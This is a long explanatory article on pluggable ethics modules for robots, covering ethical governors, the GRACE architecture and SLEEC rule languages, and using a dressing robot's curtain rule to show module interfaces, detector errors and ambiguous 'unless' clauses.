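# Pluggable Ethics Modules in Robot Planning and Control

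## What an ethics module is and where it sits in a robot

An ethics module is a separate part of a robot's software that judges, restricts or selects the robot's actions according to stated ethical rules. Engineers write the rules, sometimes with carers, lawyers or the people who will live with the robot, and the module applies them while the robot runs. "Pluggable" means an operator could, at least in principle, swap one module for another without rebuilding the rest of the robot. The idea comes from machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy in which researchers try to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implementation to the "ethical governor" that roboticist Ronald Arkin developed for autonomous weapons in the late 2000s. Researchers have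 since built modules for care robots, unmanned aircraft and robot arms.

### From a request to a motor command

The action pipeline is the chain of steps by which a robot gets from sensing to movement. Cameras, microphones and other sensors deliver raw data, which perception software turns into statements about the world, such as where a person is standing or what they have just asked for. The planner then chooses actions to reach a goal, and low-level controllers turn those actions into commands for the motors. Planning is often split into levels. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a humanoid robot with a standard three-layer controller, in which the top layer sets a goal ("deliver package"), the middle layer turns the goal into tasks ("pick up object") and the bottom layer turns tasks into movements ("move arm up").

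A common example in this literature is a robot that helps a person to dress at home. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes one with cameras to estimate the user's pose, voice recognition to take instructions, and a smart watch on the user's wrist that detects falls. The robot is also connected to a human support team and to the home automation system, which lets it switch lights and open or close curtains.

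Suppose a user who is undressed says "open the curtains". Voice recognition picks up the request, the planner finds that the home automation system can satisfy it, and a signal goes to the curtain motor. Although every part has worked as designed, anyone passing the window can now see in. A human carer would easily have thought of this, but a planner built only to satisfy requests has no step that checks whether the user is dressed.

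Townsend and colleagues wanted the robot to follow instructions, out of respect for people's autonomy, and to protect privacy. Under their rule, the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and says why. Because this refusal could itself badly upset the user, they added a second exception that has the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed. That exception is open to doubt, since a person in great distress may be badly placed to decide who sees them naked. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the people with a stake in the robot. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) restates the rule, with both exceptions, as an if-then-else chain.

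### Built-in good behaviour and explicit reasoning

A programmer could fix the curtain problem without an ethics module by writing the curtain function so that it never runs while the camera software reports bare skin. The robot would then behave well here, but nothing in it would represent privacy.

The usual names for this difference come from the philosopher James Moor, who introduced them in 2006 and explained them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when an aircraft is near the ground. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a situation and work out what they should do, even where principles conflict. Moor described them as acting from ethics and not merely according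 to it. His other two kinds are ethical impact agents and full ethical agents. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. He thought research should aim for explicit agents and could proceed without settling whether a robot might ever become a full one.

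An ethics module makes a robot explicitly ethical in a fairly modest sense. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, count a machine as explicitly ethical if one can find normative premises directly in its programming or reasoning process. A module containing the curtain rule meets this definition. Moor's standard is higher, because he expected the machine to find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. In the dressing robot, people settled the conflict between autonomy and privacy before they wrote the rule. The distinction between implicit and explicit is also less sharp than the names suggest. A module with a single rule could produce exactly the same behaviour as a hard-coded block on the curtain motor, although they differ in whether anyone can find, read and change the rule.

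### Three places to connect it

Designers can attach a module before the planner, inside it or after it. Written out as a line, with the ethical parts in capitals:

sensing → perception → LIMITS → planner with CONSTRAINTS OR VALUES → proposed action → CHECK → motor commands

When it runs before planning, the module uses the perceived situation to narrow what the planner may consider. If the user is undressed, it would rule out any action that exposes them to view from outside. The planner can still look for another way to help. If the user wanted the curtains open because the room was dark, it could turn on a light instead. The Moral Module in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) works at this point, although the same design also has a Guard that checks the planned action.

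Inside the planner, ethics becomes part of the calculation that picks the action. It can be a hard constraint that no plan may break, or a value that the planner weighs against its other goals, so that exposing the user carries a large penalty and ignoring the request carries some penalty. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds ethics into an agent that learns from rewards and penalties. Its ethics module has a reasoning unit that derives obligations and then calls submodules meant to guarantee that the agent meets them. Keeping these parts separate matters for swapping them, because if the ethics is only in the reward, the agent absorbs it during training, and changing a rule probably means training again.

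A module placed after planning permits, blocks or alters each action the planner proposes. This kind of module is called a governor, after Arkin's. If the planner proposes opening the curtains and the governor finds that the user is undressed, the governor withholds the signal and triggers the spoken explanation. This arrangement is the easiest to add to an existing robot because it needs only the planner's output and some facts about the scene, but a veto alone leaves the user with closed curtains and no help. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed were reactive, vetoing or ranking the options the underlying system offered, though several of the builders acknowledged that a module should also be able to suggest alternatives.

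Real designs do not always put the ethics module in one place. Nallur's list of the options in Arkin's architecture includes, besides the governor, an ethical behavioural control that constrains unethical plans and an ethical adaptor that transforms unethical actions into acceptable ones. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft whose planner returned several candidate plans, each with a note of the ethical principles it would affect. A separate agent then ranked the plans by an ethical policy. ETHAN is harder to place because the ranking happens after planning but depends on the planner's notes.

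### Why engineers want a separate part

The most obvious reason to make ethics a separate module is that it can be replaced. As Nallur points out, people expect different ethics from a self-driving car and a healthcare robot, and a module lets the builder change the rules without touching the motor control. Arkin's group partly showed this when they reused the governor layout, first built for weapons, to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. They kept the basic architecture but used new rules and a new method of reasoning with them.

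Testing is perhaps the stronger reason for a modular design. Dennis and Fisher argue that it lets engineers verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the perception that feeds it. In one fairly simple care-robot study they cite, the ethical principle split the space of options into 13 regions, which leaves room for mistakes both in coding the rules and in stating rules that match what people value. Formal checking is also slow, which favours keeping the part under test small. Nallur reports that verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft's decision-making took four days.

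Auditors also know where to look when a robot's ethics are in a separate module. Nallur discusses a humanoid robot whose ethics depended on numerical scores for good and bad outcomes, and warns that a typo that was still valid code could completely reverse its priorities. Putting the scores in a module does not prevent the error, but it makes it easier to find. People outside the engineering team can also dispute a rule more easily when they can find it. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which places GRACE in a line of designs going back to Arkin's governor, says the newer designs gain interpretability and contestability by separating moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. A user's daughter who objects to the "highly distressed" exception can point to it and ask for its removal, which she could not do if it were encoded in the weights of a neural network.

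An ethics module may add little computing time. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports negligible runtime overhead for a separate subsystem that enforced ethical rules, in simulation and on a real humanoid robot. A bigger problem is that governors judge individual actions or short plans, which *Mechanical Conscience* criticizes. Each refusal to adjust the curtains might be justified, but a robot that refuses twenty times in one day could still be treating its user badly.

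### Whether ethics comes apart from the rest

The main doubt about ethics modules is that ethical judgement may not separate cleanly from perception and planning. Before the rule can run, software has to decide whether a person in a towel, or with one arm in a shirt, counts as "undressed", and a dressing robot will meet half-dressed people all the time. The engineer who sets that threshold makes part of the ethical decision outside the module. "Highly distressed" is no easier to determine, since the robot has to infer it from speech patterns and facial expressions.

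The module also needs more facts as its rules are refined. Townsend and colleagues observe that at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without harming the user's privacy. For a related rule, about closing the curtains before dressing someone, they make an exception for the third floor and above. To apply these refinements, the robot needs some way to tell whether it is night, whether the lights are off and which floor it is on. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) states that a robot's capabilities determine which norms are relevant to it and whether it can satisfy them. A camera lets a care robot notice that someone has fallen, but it also raises a privacy problem that a robot without a camera would not have. So a module that works in one robot may lack the facts it needs in another, or lack rules for what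 the other robot can do.

Planning causes a similar problem. A later version of an ethical layer from the Bristol Robotics Lab, which simulates the outcomes of candidate actions and scores them, could choose only from the limited set of options that the robot's controller gave it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that the controller was already using ethical considerations implicitly when it generated those options.

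The early evidence that modules work does little to settle this, because much of it comes from tests that avoided the hard part, which is establishing the facts of a situation. Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies they reviewed either used very simple methods to establish the facts or got them from an outside source. Arkin's group explicitly assumed accurate target discrimination. In March 2026, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* still described a gap in real-time designs that combine learned perception with readable symbolic rules.

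Dennis and Fisher respond by proposing to divide the work further. Several evidence-gathering components, each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, report to an arbiter that applies the rules. This makes the entanglement easier to inspect but does not remove it, and they say the architecture solves none of the challenges they list. The doubt therefore seems more damaging to the hope of one module for any robot than to the practice of keeping rules in a separate part. Much depends on whether a module can work with a short, stable list of facts. In the curtains example, the list already includes clothing, distress and lighting, and it grew whenever someone thought about the case longer.

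### Which ethics goes in

A module also needs a moral theory, which is an account of what makes an action right. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Applying it to the curtains would mean weighing the harm of exposure against the distress of a refusal, so someone has to estimate how large each one is.

In duty-based (deontological) theories, an action is right if it follows certain rules or duties, and a good result does not excuse breaking one. "Respect the user's instructions" and "protect the user's privacy" are both plausible duties, but they are hard to apply when they conflict.

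Virtue theories start from character and judge actions by what a kind or tactful person would do. This is a natural way to describe a good carer, but it is hard to program because it is unclear what a machine's character would be or how anyone would measure it.

Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate all three with a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway. The pain she spares him outweighs the amusement the teenagers lose, she fulfils a duty to help people in distress, and she shows benevolence and courage. All three theories approve of what she does, though they may disagree about the curtains. It is not always possible to tell from a module which theory its builders held, since a list of rules chosen to maximise long-run well-being may look the same as a list of duties. The point where the module connects to the robot also has some influence on which theory fits.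 *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making* observes that teaching ethics through rewards fits naturally with theories that judge by consequences, and a veto after planning seems to suit duties better.

It is hard to say how common modular designs have been, because the two main surveys did not count them. Both date from 2020, so they don't cover later work. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 48 machines from 49 papers. About half drew on a single type of theory, about a quarter combined several, and none used virtue ethics alone. Their nearest category to a pluggable module is "configurable ethics", for frameworks that let the installer choose the theory. It held four papers, a little under 10%, but some separate modules, including Arkin's governor and the Bristol ethical layers, appear under other headings. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. Nallur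 compared ten implementations in detail and marked three as evaluated in user studies. He also found it unclear in some cases whether a system represented actions independently of ethics, which is necessary for the ethics to be removable.

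## What the robot and the module must tell each other

An operator can swap one ethics module for another only if both connect to the robot in the same way. Software engineers describe such a connection with a contract, which lists what each side must supply and what it gets back. Machine ethics doesn't seem to have a standard contract. Dennis and Fisher found that even the ethical features that systems considered varied widely, from "readiness", which mostly meant how much charge the robot had left, to "good". Still, existing designs show most of what a contract would have to cover.

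### What the module needs

Every module needs facts about the situation, in a form that its rules can use. Arkin's governor gathered evidence, put it into logical form and only then tested it against prohibitions and obligations. For the curtains, the facts would include that the user has asked for them to be opened, that the user is undressed, and whether the user is highly distressed. The robot and the module must use the same words with the same meaning. If the robot reports "skin visible" and the rule mentions "undressed", the rule never applies, and the curtains open without any error message.

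The module also needs at least one candidate action. A governor can work with a single proposal, but a module that ranks actions needs several. It can't recommend switching on a lamp if the planner sent only "open the curtains". The first ethical layer from the Bristol Robotics Lab divided the robot's surroundings into discrete positions and evaluated every possible action.

Some modules also need predictions. The Bristol layers simulated what nearby people and other robots would do, using simplified assumptions about where they were heading, so that the robot could step in when someone was about to walk into danger. Dennis and Fisher think that simulation works for physical safety but not for risks to a person's autonomy, and that it probably can't establish privacy risks within small groups such as families and health workers. In the curtain case, a simulation could work out which windows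 across the street have a view of the user, but not whether the user minds being seen.

Facts and predictions can both be wrong, so the contract should state whether they come with a measure of confidence. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the evidence could also include the severity of an effect and the number of people affected. The contract must also set a deadline. A governor that monitors conversations between a patient and a caregiver has more time to reason than a module that must prevent a collision.

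### What the module may return

A verdict can take several forms, and each one requires something different from the rest of the robot.

| Verdict | In the curtain case | What the robot needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Opening the curtains is forbidden | Another plan, or a safe default |
| Permitted action types | Anything that protects the user's privacy | A planner that accepts types, and a test of whether an action belongs to one |
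| Ranking | Lamp first, doing nothing second, curtains last | Several candidate actions |
| Required action | Keep the curtains closed and explain why | A way to interrupt the current task |
| Reason | The user is undressed | A planner or a speech system that can use it |

Earlier systems cover much of this range. Arkin's first governor returned vetoes, and the version for people with Parkinson's disease chose interventions, such as a spoken remark or a gesture. GenEth, which learned its ethical principle from ethicists' judgements, compared options two at a time by how far they differed on each ethical feature. Its builders later connected it to a simulated humanoid robot with six possible actions, including charging itself and reminding a patient to take medication.

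An engineer can turn a ranking into a veto by forbidding every action that scores below a threshold, although choosing the threshold is itself an ethical decision. The reverse doesn't work, because a veto on opening the curtains doesn't show whether turning on the lamp is better than doing nothing.

Vetoes have a more basic limit, which Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, explains using the distinction between safety and liveness properties in formal verification. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any run of the robot that violates it has a finite beginning that no later behaviour can repair. "Never expose an undressed user" is a safety property, since nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the exposure. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens,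 and every finite beginning can still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Open the curtains at some point after the user has dressed" is a liveness property, since the robot could still open them later however long it has waited. A filter can therefore never catch the robot violating it.

Dargasz separates moral constraints from moral tasks. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may meet people and where people sometimes fall into the water. The robot must not push anyone off, and a filter on its actions can enforce this constraint. Rescuing someone from the water is a task, so the robot has to stop its delivery and hand control to a component trained for rescues. A module that can only forbid actions cannot request that switch.

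The contract also has to cover cases where the rules permit no action. Dargasz notes that zero tolerance for both pushing and drowning could rule out every action in a dilemma. The dressing robot would face the same problem if one rule forbade exposing the user and another forbade refusing a highly distressed user. It would then need a default. If the default is to do nothing, the curtains stay closed, so whoever chose it has settled the conflict in favour of privacy.

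### GRACE in three steps

GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment") probably has the most explicit contract so far. Felix Jahn, Kevin Baum and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) published it in January 2026. It grew out of an earlier design for agents that learn from rewards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) proposed giving such agents a module that derives obligations from reasons and uses those obligations to restrict the agent to actions that conform with the reasons.

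*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* starts from an ordinary agent, which updates its internal state with each new observation and then applies one function, called its policy, to pick an action. GRACE replaces the policy with three functions:

```
Φ_perm = MM[b_MM](o_t)
a_prop = DMM[b_DMM](Φ_perm, o_t)
a_t    = Guard[b_G](a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t)
```

Here t is the current time step and o_t is what the robot observes at that step. MM is the Moral Module, DMM is the decision-making module, which contains the planner, and Guard is the final check. Each has its own internal state b, which holds its memory and, for the Moral Module, its rules. Φ_perm is the set of action types the Moral Module permits, a_prop is the action the decision-making module proposes, and a_t is the action the robot carries out.

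The paper's example is a therapy chatbot, but the same steps apply to the curtains. The observation contains a spoken request and a camera image of an undressed user. Suppose one rule in the Moral Module treats an explicit wish as a reason to follow it, another treats a user's being undressed as a reason to protect their privacy, and the privacy rule has higher priority. Both rules apply and their conclusions conflict, so the privacy rule takes precedence and Φ_perm contains only "protect the user's privacy". The decision-making module looks for the most useful action of that type and proposes switching on the lamp. The Guard confirms that this action is of the permitted type, and the robot switches on the lamp. If the decision-making module had proposed opening the curtains, the Guard would have blocked the action and could have asked for a new proposal or offered an alternative.

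Without a priority between the two rules, the Moral Module returns both types and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. This is questionable, because a planner built to satisfy requests will probably open the curtains. The algorithm in Dargasz's thesis instead picked at random among sets of compatible rules, which leaves the user's privacy to chance.

The equations also leave open what a set of types means. The Guard accepts an action if it fits at least one permitted type, which makes sense when the types are alternatives. But suppose an undressed user asks for more light. Turning on the lamp satisfies both "protect the user's privacy" and "give the user more light", so the two types are compatible and both would be in the set. Taken literally, the test would also accept opening the curtains, because that gives the user more light. A contract needs to specify whether an action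 must fit every type in the set or at least one.

Reasons are an optional output of the Moral Module. The paper recommends them because without them the planner may need unreasonable effort to learn why certain actions are forbidden. A planner told only that opening the curtains is forbidden might next try opening them halfway. If the module also reports that the user is undressed, the planner can offer to help them into a dressing gown before opening the curtains.

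### From "protect privacy" to a motor signal

All of this depends on someone or something deciding which actions protect privacy. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* distinguishes three levels. A primitive action is something the robot can execute directly, such as sending a signal to the curtain motor, and is the only kind of action its motors respond to. A macro action is a course of behaviour made up of primitive actions and the states of the world between them. Moral rules concern action types (the paper's term is "macro action type"), which are conditions that a macro action either meets or doesn't, such as "protect the user's privacy".

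The paper links actions to action types with the notation a ⊨_s φ, which means that action a, carried out in state s, counts as an instance of type φ. It borrows a point from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Likewise, the signal to the curtain motor is an electrical pulse, a response to a request and, if the user is undressed and someone is outside, an exposure, and one cannot tell from the signal alone which of these descriptions matters.

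In the therapy example, the match is easy to check. The chatbot proposes to phone a number to report that a patient may hurt themselves. With little more than a list of numbers, the Guard can reject the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. The curtain example requires a judgement about who can see in, and the answer may depend on what happens next. Opening the curtains while the user is dressed protects privacy well enough, and so does helping the user undress while the curtains are closed. But a robot that opens the curtains and then helps the user undress exposes the user, although neither action looks wrong when the Guard checks it separately. To catch this, the Guard has to keep track of whether the curtains are open or predict that the user is about to undress.

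It is even unclear whether an exception belongs in the Moral Module or the Guard. An engineer could write Townsend and colleagues' exception for a dark room at night into the Moral Module, so that the privacy rule applies only when people outside can see in. Or the engineer could leave the rule alone and have the Guard classify opening the curtains in the dark as an action that protects privacy. The robot would behave the same way in both versions, but in the second, part of the ethics is in the Guard, where someone reading the rules wouldn't find it.

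The paper calls this difficulty the interface challenge and notes that the Guard's check may be exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others. It leaves to future work the logical language for action types and the automatic construction of a Guard from that language, which together are most of the problem for a home robot.

### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the user is undressed but the camera software reports that they are dressed. The privacy rule doesn't apply, so the Moral Module permits following the request, the decision-making module proposes opening the curtains, and the Guard lets the signal through. Each module has worked correctly given the camera software's report. The term o_t appears in all three equations, and if all three modules rely on the same camera software, the Guard repeats the error it might have caught. GRACE allows each module its own observations,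 so the Guard could use a separate sensor, or even ask the user "Are you dressed?", which would make it a more independent check.

Reporting a dressed user as undressed does less damage than the opposite mistake, because the robot refuses and explains that the user is undressed, and the user can correct it. This works only if the module returns a reason and the robot has some way to accept the correction.

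A contract that carries probabilities can treat the two mistakes differently. Let p be the probability that the user is undressed, E the harm of exposing them and R the harm of refusing someone who is dressed, and assume for simplicity that the other two outcomes do no harm. Opening the curtains then has an expected harm of p × E, and keeping them closed has an expected harm of (1 − p) × R. The robot should keep them closed whenever

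p > R / (E + R).

If exposing a user is ten times as bad as needlessly refusing to open the curtains, the robot should refuse whenever the probability that the user is undressed is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a user in a towel, the software might estimate that probability at 30%, so the curtains should stay closed. But if the software converts every estimate below 50% to "dressed" before passing it to the module, the robot will open them. A 50% cut-off is right only if exposure is no worse than a needless refusal, and the person who set it may not have considered this case.

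GRACE can use probabilities, but awkwardly. The decision-making module may estimate how likely an action is to fit a permitted type and weigh this alongside the action's usefulness for its goal. This puts the goal and the norm back into one calculation, so a planner that gives weight to finishing requests could choose an action with a 20% chance of exposing the user. The Guard would need its own minimum probability to prevent this, which someone would also have to choose.

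Detector errors also complicate repairs. When a human overseer objects to something the robot did, the Moral Module checks whether it permitted the wrong types or whether the action failed to match them. After a missed detection, the permitted types were wrong, so the Moral Module would search its rules for a gap. But the privacy rule already existed, and adding or promoting a rule wouldn't improve the camera's detection.

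### The case against a single policy

A robot could avoid these complications by learning one policy that covers both its goals and its norms. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* calls this "flattening" and argues that it has four bad effects. The policy is opaque, because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether the robot kept the curtains closed for privacy or because closed curtains were common in its training data. It is brittle, because norms learned only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. It also lacks the explicit rule that people could contest and the small part that they could verify in a separate module.

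The argument is weaker against single policies with explicit norms. Dargasz's thesis describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that trains an agent on the combined reward

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where R₀ rewards the agent's own task, R_N penalises violations of norms and R_E rewards praiseworthy acts. An algorithm finds the smallest weight w at which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal, meaning that it collects as much of the ethical reward as possible. Here the norms are written down, anyone can dispute the penalties, and there is a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if training gets close enough to an optimal policy, and the finished agent still doesn't show which norm led to a given action. Dargasz compared her own reason-based agent with this approach in simulation and considered the results promising for hers.

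Separation also has a drawback, because some faults of a single policy reappear in the parts around the rules. The software that decides whether someone is undressed is probably a neural network, which is opaque and may fail on clothes it hasn't met before. A user can contest the privacy rule but will find it harder to contest a cut-off inside the camera software. Errors in the surrounding parts can also undermine what a proof guarantees. ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft, was formally verified to choose a plan that violates an ethical principle only if all the other available plans are worse. The proof relies on the planner's notes about which principles each plan would violate. If a note wrongly reports that a plan involves no collision, the aircraft can crash even though the theorem is true.

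Separation still seems worthwhile, mainly because it helps people find out what went wrong after a failure. If the robot logs what passes between its parts, an investigator can check whether the facts were wrong, whether the rules led to the wrong conclusion, or whether the Guard accepted an action that didn't fit. With a single policy, the investigator would have only an observation and an action to examine. This only works if the robot logs the facts as well as the verdict, so the contract should require both.

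### How far GRACE has got

So far GRACE is mostly a design. The therapy chatbot is hypothetical, and the paper works through its conversations as examples. The paper also cites two proof-of-concept implementations as evidence that the approach is feasible, one for agents that learn from rewards and one for language models, but gives no measurements from either.

The first of these appears to continue the prototype from Dargasz's thesis, which worked in a simulated version of the bridge world. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts as labels, so the agent never had to recognise a drowning person from a camera image. A rule-based program also took the place of the human judge who was meant to correct the agent. The tests therefore show that an agent can learn rules from corrections and then follow them, but they can't show how the design would perform with bad perception or feedback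 from real people. The thesis also discusses the criticism that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

According to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, the researchers presented GRACE in Paris in February 2026. The proceedings version of *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* still describes the full implementation, an open-source toolbox, as under development. The planned evaluation will measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, and how reliably the agent follows its norms. It will also include studies with human overseers. No such evaluation seems to have appeared by October 2026.

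### What makes two modules interchangeable

Suppose a care home wants to replace its dressing robot's ethics module with one from another supplier. The simplest safe condition is that the new module needs the same facts as the old one and returns the same kind of verdict. A module that needs fewer facts will also work, but one that needs more will not. For example, its privacy rule might apply only when the user is "visible from outside", which the robot never reports. If the module treats the missing fact as false, the robot will open the curtains for any undressed user who asks. If it treats the fact as true, the robot will refuse even in the dark. A contract has to specify in advance how the module treats missing facts.

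The planner must also be able to use the verdict. GRACE's designers say it can contain agents of virtually any design, but their decision-making module is a version of the original agent adapted to take permitted action types as an input. If a robot's planner accepts only goals, the robot could use only the Guard, and GRACE could only veto actions. The Guard also needs a test for every action type that the Moral Module may return. If the new supplier's rules mention "preserve the user's dignity" and the Guard tests only for privacy, the care home must extend or replace the Guard too. Suppliers could avoid this by agreeing on a shared list of action types and tests for them, but that list would then contain much of the ethics.

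Two modules can satisfy the same contract and still produce different decisions about opening the curtains. The therapy chatbot starts with a rule for protecting private information and a higher-priority rule for following a patient's explicit wishes. A dressing robot with the same priorities would open the curtains for an undressed user who asked.

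## How ethical rules are written for a robot

Two modules that exchange the same kinds of facts and verdicts with a robot can still disagree, because their rules differ. A principle such as "respect the user's privacy" is too general for a robot to apply because it doesn't mention specifics such as curtains or clothes. Townsend and colleagues developed a method for turning such principles into rules that a robot can follow. These are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are based on. Later work on the dressing robot builds on this method.

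### From a principle to a rule

The people with a stake in the robot begin by naming the principles that matter to them, such as privacy and autonomy. They then go through the robot's capabilities and ask which principles each one could affect. For the dressing robot, opening the curtains affects both privacy and autonomy.

From this they write a preliminary rule with a trigger and a response, such as "when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them." Next they look for cases where following the rule would violate one of their principles. For each case they add a defeater, which is an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the response. They then examine the defeater the same way, which is how the exception for an undressed user led to the one for a highly distressed user.

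Starting from the robot's capabilities keeps the work manageable, because a robot that can't move the curtains doesn't need a rule about them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight people wrote 233 rules based on descriptions of what various systems could do. Two were engineers, and the rest came from fields such as law, philosophy, psychology and medicine. They found the writing slow and frustrating. If someone misspelled a name or forgot to define an event, the software didn't point out the mistake, so they had to guess what was wrong. The team later built an editor that catches such errors and completes names as people type.

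### The SLEEC language

Participants wrote their rules in SLEEC DSL, a small formal language meant to read almost like English. ("DSL" stands for "domain-specific language".) It describes everything in terms of events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as low, medium and high. The names of events begin with a capital letter and those of measures with a small one:

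```
event   OpenCurtainRequest
event   OpenCurtain
event   ExplainRefusal
measure underDressed: boolean
measure highlyDistressed: boolean
```

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a simple version of the curtain rule:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
  unless underDressed
```

A rule's meaning is defined using traces. A trace records the robot's behaviour as a series of moments, each with a clock time, the events that happened then and the value of every measure. If the rule is triggered at time *d*, the robot fulfils "OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" when the curtains open between *d* and *d* + 30, and "not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" when they don't open in that interval. A response without a time limit is due at the moment of the trigger.

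An "unless" clause with no response of its own removes a requirement to act but doesn't forbid the action. Feng and colleagues translate the rule above into "when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes". If the user is undressed, this rule requires nothing, so the robot may either open the curtains or leave them closed. Feng and colleagues give it as an example of a rule that fails to prevent a privacy violation. To forbid opening the curtains, the rule's author has to add a response to the "unless" clause.

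"Otherwise" covers a response that fails. Suppose the curtain motor might jam:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
  then OpenCurtain within 5 minutes
  otherwise CallSupport within 10 minutes
```

If a dressed user asks at 8:00 for the curtains to be opened and they are still closed at 8:05, the robot has until 8:15 to call the human support team, because the fallback's ten minutes start when the first deadline passes. Whether "unless" applies depends on the facts when the request arrives, while "otherwise" applies only if the robot then fails to open the curtains in time.

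### The curtain rule with both defeaters

With both exceptions, the rule that Townsend and colleagues wrote is roughly as follows:

```
when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, open them,
  unless the user is undressed,
    in which case keep them closed and explain why,
  unless the user is highly distressed,
    in which case open them
```

Each defeater overrides everything before it. The table gives the result for every combination of the two conditions, with the defeaters in this order and in the opposite order.

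| Clothing | Highly distressed? | Rule as written | Defeaters in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | No | Open | Open |
| Dressed | Yes | Open | Open |
| Undressed | No | Keep closed and explain | Keep closed and explain |
| Undressed | Yes | Open | Keep closed and explain |

Only the last row changes, and people are most likely to argue about that row. A rule-writer who puts the distress clause last gives the user's distress priority over privacy, perhaps without noticing.

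To express the full rule in the simplified form that Feng and colleagues use for analysis, an engineer needs three rules:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and (not underDressed or highlyDistressed)
  then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed and not highlyDistressed
  then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed and not highlyDistressed
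  then ExplainRefusal within 1 minute
```

The time limits cause trouble because the robot checks the measures only at the moment of the request. If a dressed user asks at 8:00 and starts to undress at 8:10, a robot that opens the curtains at 8:15 has followed all three rules. The opposite case is merely annoying. An undressed user asks at 8:00, the robot refuses, and the user gets dressed and asks again at 8:06. The ban from the first request lasts until 8:30, so the user has to wait at least 24 minutes. If the first rule had a limit of 20 minutes instead of 30, the second request would require the robot to open the curtains by 8:26, while the ban still applied. Software can find this kind of conflict before anyone installs the rules.

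Shortening the ban to one minute doesn't help much, because after that minute the robot is allowed to open the curtains even if the user is still undressed. People want the ban to last until the user is dressed, but the grammar that Feng and colleagues give has no word for "until". An engineer could work around this by adding a recurring event, such as a clothing check every 30 seconds, and forbidding the robot from opening the curtains for the next minute whenever a check finds the user undressed and not highly distressed. The robot then behaves more sensibly, but the rule is less like anything a carer would say.

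### Why "unless" is ambiguous

Logicians often treat "p unless q" as "p or q, or both", a reading associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. With one defeater, this agrees with the translation by Feng and colleagues, in which the curtains must open if the user isn't undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* argues that this reading fails with two defeaters, because there are two ways to combine them.

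Let p mean "the curtains open", q "the user is undressed" and r "the user is highly distressed", and suppose that the user has asked for the curtains to be opened. One possibility is a single chain, p ∨ q ∨ r, where ∨ is the inclusive "or". The other is to attach each defeater to the default separately and require both parts, which gives (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), where ∧ means "and". These formulas are not equivalent:

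| Clothing | Highly distressed? | Intended | p ∨ q ∨ r | (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | No | Open | Must open | Must open |
| Dressed | Yes | Open | Either | Must open |
| Undressed | No | Keep closed | Either | Must open |
| Undressed | Yes | Open | Either | Either |

The third row is the worst, because the second formula requires the robot to open the curtains on a calm, undressed user, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The first formula allows the robot to keep the curtains closed but doesn't require it to. Neither formula can forbid opening them, because both are true whenever p is true.

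Part of the problem is that these formulas omit the responses attached to the defeaters, and stating "keep the curtains closed" as a requirement would fix some of it. A formal language with a fixed translation also gives the computer only one reading of a sentence, but the lawyer or carer who wrote it may have meant something else, and no check for logical consistency is guaranteed to reveal that.

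*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* replaces "unless" with a chain of tests that the robot carries out in order:

```
IF the user is dressed, open the curtains
ELSE IF the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed
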